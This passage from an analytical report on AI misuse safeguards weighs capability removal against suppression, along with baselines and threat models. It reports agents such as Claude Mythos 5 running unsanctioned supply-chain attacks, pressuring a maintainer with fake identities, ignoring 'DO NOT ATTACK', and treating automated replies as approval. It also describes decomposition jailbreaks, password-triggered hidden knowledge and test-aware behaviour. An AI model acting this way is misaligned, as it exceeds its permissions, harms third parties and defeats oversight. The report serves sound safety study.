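Most existing tests couldn't measure this uplift, because weak models already passed them or models with safeguards didn't refuse the questions. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates from WMDP questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, models with safeguards refused, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria. The table gives the share that attackers got right.

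| Strong model | Asked directly | Combined with a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |

The method helped most with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48% of the harmless-looking ones derived from them. The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift because the 1.3% reflects refusals, and the weak model could always guess. If guessing scores 25%, as it does on WMDP, the uplift is about 26 percentage points. Answering fifty multiple-choice questions is also much easier than building a weapon, and the models tested are no longer the strongest.

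Refusal training can't stop such an attacker, because no single question gives the model a reason to refuse. Classifiers that read one question at a time have the same difficulty. A standard classifier rated a question from a harmful task as more suspicious than one from a harmless task only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Brown and colleagues did better by keeping each user's most suspicious questions and judging them together. This raised the figure from 71% to 86% for the larger of two classifiers, but false alarms rose sharply when most of a user's questions were ordinary. The method also depends on the provider knowing which questions come from the same person, which is harder when attackers use other people's accounts.

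Brown and colleagues tested refusals and monitoring, not removal. Narrow removal would probably fail for a related reason. A model that has lost the facts about dangerous pathogens can still explain general laboratory methods, interpret a failed experiment or write software, and the attacker may need only that help. The attacker can get the dangerous facts from an unfiltered open model, or supply papers containing them in the prompt. Removing enough general biology to prevent this would also deny doctors and researchers the same help.

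Suppose every attacker who fails to get the full capability can still get a fifth of the uplift by combining models. With removal, the effective bypass share is 5% + (95% × 0.2) = 24%, or 432 expected deaths a year. With suppression behind the interface, it is 2% + (98% × 0.2) = 21.6%, or 389 deaths. Both fail by a wide margin, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Removal still has an advantage when no other source has the missing facts, or when the task can't be split into parts. Even when a task can be split, the results may be worse than if the strong model had been asked directly. Brown and colleagues found this on harmless questions, which the strong model doesn't refuse.

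### When the baseline keeps rising

The argument that others already offer the same help is sound for a single release, but it can allow a large increase in risk over many. In the running example, a model may raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 in 100,000 without exceeding the threshold of 100 expected deaths. Once that model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one, which may add another 5. After 18 such releases, the chance has risen from 10 to 100 in 100,000. Every developer has stayed within the threshold without any safeguard, yet together they have added 1,800 expected deaths a year.

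Write p_k for the chance of success after the k-th release. Each developer has checked that

N × H × (p_k − p_{k−1}) ≤ T

Together, k of these checks limit the total harm only to k × T, and that limit grows as long as companies keep releasing models. In practice the harm stops growing only when attackers succeed every time. The same problem arises when releases coincide. If two companies plan equally dangerous releases in the same month, each can truthfully say that its model adds no danger beyond the other's.

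The baseline in NTIA's third condition can shift in this way because it compares future models with weights already released. NTIA chose this comparison because nobody can recall those weights, but it also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. Kapoor and colleagues use the risk without open models as their baseline, which doesn't change as more open models are released. They also compare open models with closed ones, and that baseline can still shift as closed models improve.

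A fixed reference date avoids the drift. If p_ref is the chance of success on that date, the test for every later release is

N × H × (p_k − p_ref) ≤ T

The first release in the example still passes, with 100 added deaths. The second fails because the total added is 200. An absolute threshold has a similar effect, but it limits N × H × p_k without using a baseline. Attackers caused 200 expected deaths a year before the first release, so an absolute limit of 300 deaths a year would give the same verdicts.

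The two rules give different results when something other than AI changes the risk. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, an absolute limit allows new models to add less risk, and if vaccines improve, it allows them to add more. With a reference date, someone has to estimate what attackers could have done at that time and separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes since then. This is difficult, but some evidence exists. The group without AI in Hong and colleagues' trial provides a record, unaffected by later model releases, of what novices could do with the internet in the summer of 2025.

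Once other companies have pushed the total past the limit, a fixed rule forbids even a model that adds nothing to it. Legitimate users then lose a useful product while attackers keep using the older models. The rule works well only if it binds most developers before the limit is reached, which no company can arrange by itself. A company acting alone needs the current baseline to find out whether removal would prevent any harm, and the fixed baseline to see whether its release is another step in the series.

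The help available elsewhere can also decrease. A developer might release a model's weights because a rival's served model is easy to jailbreak. If the rival then repairs its safeguards, the released model becomes the easiest source of the capability, and its developer can't take it back.

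## When the model itself might use the capability

Every adversary considered so far is a person who wants something from the model, but a model can also cause harm by acting on its own. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to work through a task over many steps. An agent that can break into computers may do so during a task even if nobody asked it to. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as the two routes by which GPT-6 Astra could cause severe cyber harm.

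Keeping the model behind an interface offers little protection here, because the model doesn't need a jailbreak or stolen weights to reach its own capability. If the developer has only trained the model to hold back, safety depends on how the model tends to act when a forbidden method would work. Removing the capability prevents the model from using it regardless of those tendencies.

The formula for added harm needs some changes. Let A be the number of tasks a year in which an agent could misuse the capability, and u the share in which it tries. Let e be the share of those attempts that get past classifiers, monitoring and network restrictions, and p the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Then

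Added harm a year = A × u × e × p × H

The number of attempts, N, becomes A × u, and the bypass share, b, becomes e. The uplift becomes the whole chance of success, p, because nobody would have made the attempt without the agent. What attackers could get elsewhere no longer matters. The relevant alternative is whatever agent the customer would have used instead, which might behave just as badly.

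Suppose, using invented figures, that agents carry out a million such tasks a year, that one task in 10,000 leads to an attempt, and that 1% of attempts would succeed if nothing blocked them. There would then be one successful attack a year. Either network restrictions that stop 99% of attempts or training that makes attempts a hundred times rarer would reduce this to one a century. Removal lowers p, and can do so even if u is high.

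### Roger's case for removing knowledge

Fabien Roger, who developed the test of unlearned facts with Aghyad Deeb, argued in 2024 that removal could limit the harm done by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend). With a reliable method, a developer could make a version of a model that lacks chosen areas of specialised knowledge, such as those most useful for causing mass harm or escaping human control. That version would be less dangerous even if it tried to do either.

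Some knowledge is so hard to rediscover that removing it would hold back even a model that could reason at length unseen. A model could work out other knowledge given enough time, but today's models do much of their long reasoning in written text, called a chain of thought. If this easier knowledge were removed, the model would have to rebuild it where a monitor might notice.

Roger also thought developers could check whether removal had worked, even if the model concealed remaining knowledge. A misaligned model could deliberately fail an ordinary exam, but the fine-tuning test is harder to fail on purpose because training on some of the facts makes the model more likely to reveal any others it retains. Developers have no comparably direct test of whether a model will refrain from using a capability in a situation it has never encountered.

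One objection is that the test may be too strict, because removal might leave a gap so clearly outlined that a little training fills it in. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the knowledge had never been removed. Roger replied that such a gap offers little safety anyway, since a misaligned model might also notice it and work out what was missing. For example, if a developer had replaced every fact with its opposite, the model could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

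A harder problem is that tamper resistance, which helps against people who steal or download a model, would make this test less trustworthy. If a developer found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a model might appear to forget a subject but recall it whenever a prompt contained a secret password. Fine-tuning without the password would not recover the facts, even though they were still in the weights. Roger thought strong tamper resistance was hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and independent tests since then have mostly supported him. This makes open-weight models harder to safeguard, but it also makes the test more reliable.

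Roger expected removal to help while dangerous and useful models still resemble today's, but not to restrain far more capable systems. Developers can't remove general reasoning without making a model useless, and a model may rediscover what it has lost. More capable models can rediscover more. Existing unlearning methods had mostly failed his own test, so he was describing what a better method would make possible.

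An agent with open internet access can look facts up, so it may not need to rediscover them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the relevant text was in the prompt. Removal therefore works best for an agent when combined with limits on what it can read.

### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face's systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved. Neither the agents' own restraint nor their containment prevented the breach. Help Net Security doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, so we can't tell from its account whether the agents would have got as far with a released product's classifiers running.

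Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of these actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

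In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agents had not escaped from anything, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

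Anthropic found four incidents across seven runs of its own evaluations. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model discounts evidence that its target is real. It found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the threat model doesn't require a hostile model, and may require only one that persists at a hard task.

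These incidents show how much u depends on the task. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. Of those transcripts, 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. Seven runs in 9.2 million is about one in 1.3 million, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 on AISI's challenge. In most of the 9.2 million, the model probably had no reason to attack anyone, so neither figure can serve as a general value of u.

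### Simulations of the same behaviour

AISI then built a test of this behaviour in which nothing could reach a real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, most of which open with a summary of failed attempts at a hard security challenge. Internet access seems to be available by accident, but another language model generates the response to every command. Souly and colleagues switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. Nobody asked for a supply-chain attack, but Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

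With the classifiers off, the test measures u without e. It therefore can't show how often a released version of Astra would get this far, and Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But it does measure how a model acts when only its disposition restrains it, which is what matters for suppression by training. Staff and outside testers often work with models in that condition.

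Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope cut complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs in the same scenarios. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated that message as approval in 44% of runs.

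In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the test on eight models, again without cyber classifiers. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
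| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 seems to have a clean record more because it lacked the skill to carry out attacks than because it held back. A more capable model with the same disposition might have carried them out, so a developer can't assume that the next model will also have a clean record. This also supports removing the capability, since the model's disposition alone might not have prevented the attacks.

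The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret. These models considered that the task might be a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Astra's rate could be too high. In 89% of runs, it stated in its chain of thought that the responses to its commands were fabricated, and it might be more careful with targets it believed were real.

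Mythos 5's behavior makes that excuse less convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the task from the July incident with simulated tools, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when it was asked separately, with the same information, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. A model's answers about what would be wrong are evidently poor evidence of how it will act as an agent.

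### Restraint, reach and removal

These results may make trained restraint look weaker than it is. The scenarios were unusually tempting, and the agents had already been told to attack something, so the tests measured whether they stayed within bounds, not whether they would start hacking unprompted. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better than Sol on most tasks but worse on very hard ones.

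Irregular, a security company, gave agents in a fictional company routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups, and some of the agents turned to offensive hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. By the 3/n rule, even 500 runs without an attempt would show only that u is probably below 0.6% on similar tasks. A rate of 0.6% would still produce 6,000 attempts in a million tasks.

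The rate can also change abruptly from one model to the next. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 attempted delivery 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1. All copies of a model share the same tendencies, so a developer that releases a worse version raises u for every customer at once. Trained restraint is useful, but it looks too variable to be the only protection against severe harm.

Removal would avoid that dependence, but cyber skills are the hardest to remove, because an agent that writes and repairs software needs most of them. Limiting what agents can reach is more practical. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. AISI concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Such limits also hinder legitimate work, since AISI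 had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and many customers' agents need the web for the same reason.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that containment also gets harder as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The network had no human defenders and its software patches dated from before September 2026, so the result doesn't show that the models could escape from a well-built test environment. But the network's builders had misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier start than planned. An environment with no outside connection leaves less room for such mistakes than one that filters its traffic.

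Specialised biology is a better candidate for removal. A programming agent rarely needs to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the developer leaves that knowledge out, the protection remains when a tester switches off the classifiers. An agent that escapes onto the internet could still learn some of it, but it would have to find and understand the material first.

Removing hacking skill wouldn't have prevented the July incidents, because they began in tests of that skill, and evaluators can't measure a skill in a model that lacks it.

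## How to choose the assumptions

A developer's finding that suppression is good enough depends on assumptions about whom it must stop, what access they have, and how long it must hold. If the developer doesn't write those assumptions down before testing, it can choose them afterwards to fit the result.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the ones it plans to use, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans how to reassess them regularly after release, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on them. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or check some of the evidence, and that developers share the final justification with them and publish it, with redactions if necessary.

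The planned safeguards fall into three groups: those that stop people with access from getting harmful help, those that keep dangerous people from getting access, and those that keep the first two groups working. The steps don't cover protection against model theft, so a developer that follows them still needs a separate estimate of that risk.

Most of the assumptions belong in the first step. A company can turn a rule for its users, such as a ban on malicious cyber-attacks, into a requirement that its safeguards prevent such attacks. The institute says it is also valuable to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop and to state any other assumptions. Otherwise nobody could meet the requirement, because no safeguard stops every possible attacker.

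### Stating the threat model

A developer chooses the harm first, because the other assumptions depend on it. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each threat profile includes the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that would cause harm. The developer also has to decide how severe the harm is, for example whether it belongs in Anthropic's CB-1 class for known chemical and biological weapons or its CB-2 class for novel ones.

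The list of actors should separate groups that would use the same capability differently. NIST gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use differently. For each group, NIST suggests considering how many people it includes, what motivates it, and whether it is willing and able to cause the harm.

The developer then states what access each group has. NIST recommends considering every level of access, from a limited interface to the weights, and finding the lowest level at which testers can achieve the harmful goal. If they succeed with an ordinary account, better protection of the weights won't solve the problem. If they succeed only with the weights, the risk depends mainly on the developer's security and on whether it plans an open release.

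Limits on the attacker's skill, money and time differ enormously between documents. Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss, assumes an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and expertise in machine learning. A safeguard strong enough for the novice may be useless against either of the others.

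The period depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision to release the model. For a served model, it can be short if the developer keeps testing and can respond in time, as in Clymer and colleagues' one-month policy. For an open-weight model, the period lasts as long as people can use the copies to do harm they couldn't do otherwise.

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different baselines. Anthropic's is fixed, because its definition of CB-2 compares a team using the new model with the same team in a world where the best AI models date from 2023. For gpt-oss, OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with other models that people could already download, and that baseline rises with each release.

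In the running example, the full requirement might be that, over the next year, no more than 5.6% of novices with an ordinary account and less than $30,000 may obtain the model's full help with an attack that would kill about 10,000 people. The requirement would also state its assumptions that there are 200 attempts a year and that, without the model, the novices could use only a library and a search engine. Writing it out in full lets someone who disagrees with the verdict point to the assumption they reject.

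The last task is to decide in advance what evidence would change each assumption. The table gives some possibilities.

| Assumption | Running example | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10,000 deaths per success | Tests in which the model helps to design a more contagious pathogen |
| Actors | 200 attempts a year | Arrests, intelligence or account bans that reveal more attempts |
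| Access | An ordinary account | A theft of the weights, or a plan to offer fine-tuning |
| Skill, money and time | Novices with less than $30,000 | A tool that lets novices find jailbreaks as quickly as experts |
| Period | One year | A decision to release the weights |
| Baseline | A library and a search engine | An open model that gives similar help, or a new laboratory trial with novices |

Some of this evidence comes from outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new software for running agents and new ways to get around safeguards among the developments that can affect a model's capabilities. NIST also suggests comparing past predictions with what happened after the release of similar models. That would show whether a developer's estimates tend to be too high or too low, at least for harms common enough to count.

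### How cautious to be

Testers should be stronger than the attackers they represent, because there are fewer testers and they have less time. Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more capable on average than novices, with at least the same resources. The developer pays them large sums for getting past the safeguards, and they own no shares in the company, since shares might make them prefer to fail. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, except when making the same repairs it would make after release, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only those testers.

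Even well-paid testers may lack something an attacker has. NIST suggests compensating for this by giving testers more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. Anthropic aims to have an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This is a more useful standard than beating a single novice, since one outsider who finds a jailbreak can publish it.

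Attackers can also use AI to look for weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute has already automated the search for universal jailbreaks. With weekly repairs, someone who needs 200 hours to find each bypass has access 17% of the time. An AI tool that cuts the search to 20 hours raises that share to 67%, even though the safeguard and the person's skill are unchanged. Testers should therefore have the best tools that attackers could plausibly get during the period.

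For open weights, the period includes years in which researchers will discover new attacks. Casper and colleagues note that most tampering studies cover fine-tuning, and that researchers haven't yet properly tested tamper-resistant safeguards against several other methods, such as merging two models or deleting some of a model's weights. In the running example, removal holds the bypass share at 5%, just below the 5.6% limit. If a new method would raise the share to 90%, the developer can accept only about a 0.65% chance that someone has found it. No test run today could support a figure that low for a model people may still be using in three years.

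NIST addresses this kind of uncertainty with a margin of safety, a gap between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it will accept. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain, and it can allow for what attackers learn after release.

Assumptions can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If a developer doubles its estimates of all four terms in the formula, the expected deaths under suppression behind the interface rise from 36 a year to 576, and suppression fails even though each estimate was only moderately cautious. It seems better to use the most likely value for each term and apply one margin to the total, where everyone can see it.

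Assuming a stronger attacker isn't always more cautious. An expert is more likely than a novice to get past a safeguard, but may gain less from the model because they already know much of what it would tell them. A developer that considers only experts could conclude that the uplift is negligible and overlook how much the model could help novices.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts with suppression behind an interface, for which the running example estimates 36 expected deaths a year, below the threshold of 100. Each row changes one assumption, using values from earlier versions of the example.

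| Assumption changed | New value | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 36 |
| Harm | An attack kills a million people | 3,600 |
| Access | Anyone can download the weights | 1,620 |
| Skill | Ten skilled attackers account for half the uplift and get through 21% of the time | 198 |
| Period | Five years, with a 2% chance each year that the weights leak | 188 by the end |
| Actors | Another 100 people try because the model exists | 56 |
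| Baseline | Another source gives most of the same help | 8 |

The choice of harm changes the result most, by a factor of a hundred. For a given harm, access matters most, because moving from an interface to downloadable weights multiplies the expected deaths by 45. The changes in the next two rows also turn a pass into a failure. These rankings depend on how wide a range the developer considers for each term. For biological attacks, nobody can rule out that the number of attempts is ten times higher or lower than 200.

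For a suppressed model that anyone can download, however, the estimate starts at 1,620 expected deaths. The developer needs a reason to lower it, and can't find one in the bypass share. The release would meet the threshold if there were only 12 attempts a year instead of 200, but a developer could hardly prove that. It would also do so if other sources already supplied about 94% of the uplift, which a developer can at least investigate by comparing its model with others. The argument for an open release is therefore likely to depend mostly on the baseline, and a developer that wants to make one has a reason to choose a generous baseline.

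### Which adversaries the documents include

Companies and public bodies describe their adversaries in different ways, and some leave the choice to the developer. The table covers biological and chemical weapons unless otherwise noted.

| Document | Adversaries it describes | Well-resourced states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training | Not included |
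| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams with millions of dollars and trained scientists | Possibly, in recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any users, and insiders with the most access | Yes, in recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices at the High level and experts at the Critical level | Not singled out in these definitions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Outside this definition |
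| EU code of practice, security of weights | Outsiders without state backing, insiders and other expected attackers | Only if the developer expects them |
| NIST, all misuse | Whichever actors the developer identifies | Given as an example of a separate profile |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) requires companies that sign it to define which attackers their security is meant to stop. NIST's guidance also lets developers decide which attackers to consider, but it is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse.

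The same company may assume different adversaries for different harms. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns novices who want to create known threats. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A safeguard that mainly delays novices could therefore be adequate for biology but nearly irrelevant to cybersecurity.

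Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, it plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, bounties for jailbreaks and controls on who may use the model without the classifiers. It expects these protections to stop the model from making individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post about the 2026 rewrite, says the ASL-3 standard for deployed models is aimed at attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise.

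For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. It may do more than this minimum, but it doesn't promise to stop the adversary in its own definition of CB-2, a team with millions of dollars. For the industry, Anthropic recommends stronger protections, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably and security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups.

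### Leaving out states

In March 2025 Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current version of its policy describes a well-resourced team instead. It mentions users backed by "top-tier states" only in its industry-wide recommendation for AI that could automate the work of large research teams.

Anthropic gives a practical reason in its post on the rewrite, which the website MarketNews reprinted. It says that one company acting alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by states. The company had hoped that governments would help by the time it was necessary. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

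These reasons explain why a company may be unable to meet a standard, but they don't reduce the risk. A better argument for leaving states out is that those with their own weapons scientists gain little from a model that explains known weapons. They may also hesitate to release a disease that could spread to their own people.

Leaving states out is defensible for CB-1 but much harder to defend for CB-2. Suppose that a state programme uses the model for one attack every ten years, gets past every safeguard, and the model raises its chance of success by one percentage point. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, this adds 10 expected deaths a year, which brings the total for suppression behind the interface to 46, and it still passes. If the model helps the state create a novel pathogen that would kill a million people, this adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. A company that can't stop states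 should still include them in the estimate and say that it can't stop them.

At present, companies mostly decide for themselves what they may leave out of their threat models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria, and notes that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account and build them into reporting requirements. A company that assumed a weak adversary could then comply with its own framework while leaving the public exposed to a stronger one.

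A developer knows its safeguards better than anyone else. But it profits from a release while other people bear most of the harm, and it has no special knowledge of what foreign governments are planning. NIST says government agencies can study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings. It would make sense for a public authority to decide how much harm is tolerable and which adversaries the safeguards must withstand, and for the developer to show that its safeguards meet that standard. Britain's safety regulator divides the work in roughly this way for dangerous industrial sites.

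Anthropic similarly thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies do this through voluntary schemes until governments arrange it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to approve the company's outside reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick sympathetic reviewers, but the company still writes the policy they review.

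### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo such training, so Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a capable attacker might.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build the model from scratch but could afford a lot of further training and collect specialised data. They trained one version only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyber-attacks, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They never released these versions.

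In terms of the formula, they assumed a bypass share of 100% and asked whether the uplift was small. That is the right approach for an open-weight model with weak safeguards, because a release that is acceptable under this assumption stays acceptable however long the refusals last.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the decision depended on whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and on whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

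For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

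The extra training made little difference to the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. None of the versions beat o3, and every model tested scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably couldn't. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

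On the second question, the altered model was generally better at biology than the other open models, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another downloadable model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

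OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering its pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This seems to have achieved little, because with similar further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' filters discarded far more of the relevant material, so the result doesn't show that thorough filtering fails.

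### What the gpt-oss tests leave open

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some results had error margins of several percentage points, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack.

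OpenAI didn't apply the attack it used on gpt-oss to the other open models, so it probably underestimated what those models could do. This error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because it depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to that threshold.

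Part of the test is also less cautious than it looks, because a novice could download a version of the model that an expert had trained and shared. It looks cautious because, as Wallace and colleagues note, assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have, which they think helps to estimate an upper limit on the help a novice could get.

The test scores also can't be put into the formula. In the running example, an unprotected model meets the threshold only if it raises the chance of success by at most 5 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether three to five points on a biology test correspond to a larger or smaller increase than that. The tests are good evidence that gpt-oss was similar to what people already had, but weaker evidence that the added harm was acceptable.

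The tests used 2025 methods, but people can keep improving the downloaded model with later ones. Wallace and colleagues also recognise the problem of a rising baseline and say developers should consider absolute risk too. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach that level if progress continues.

Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI published more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, counting one family per organisation. Only the report for gpt-oss described any tests of tampering. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues caution that a company may have done things it didn't report.

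The missing tests affect other developers too. A developer that wants to show that its new open model adds little risk has to know what attackers can already do with existing open models, including after further training. If nobody has published that information, the developer has to test its rivals' models itself or use a baseline that is probably too low.

### Keeping the capability and dividing access

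OpenAI assumed that attackers could do anything to gpt-oss, so its argument for safety relied on the model's limited ability. Developers couldn't make that argument for the most capable models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5. They kept the dangerous capabilities and gave trusted and general users different versions. The argument for safety then depends on who gets which version and on whether the weights stay secret.

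The same question about a virus may be harmless from a vaccine researcher and dangerous from someone else, and no classifier can tell which by reading the request alone. Dividing access addresses this problem. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that developers verify facts about their users, such as where they work, and sort the model's answers into categories such as advanced virology. The system would give an answer only if the user's credentials matched the answer's category. The technical part, which uses small modules inside the model, is still theoretical, though GRAM shows that developers can switch off knowledge by subject in models with up to 5 billion weights.

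In October 2024, Anthropic described a simpler scheme in which it would vet partners who needed weaker safeguards, considering how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Its current policy still includes exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. NIST also suggests giving a model to a small group before the public, for example to cybersecurity professionals who can fix flaws before attackers find them. Besides limiting who can use the capability now, this could reduce the harm from a later release.

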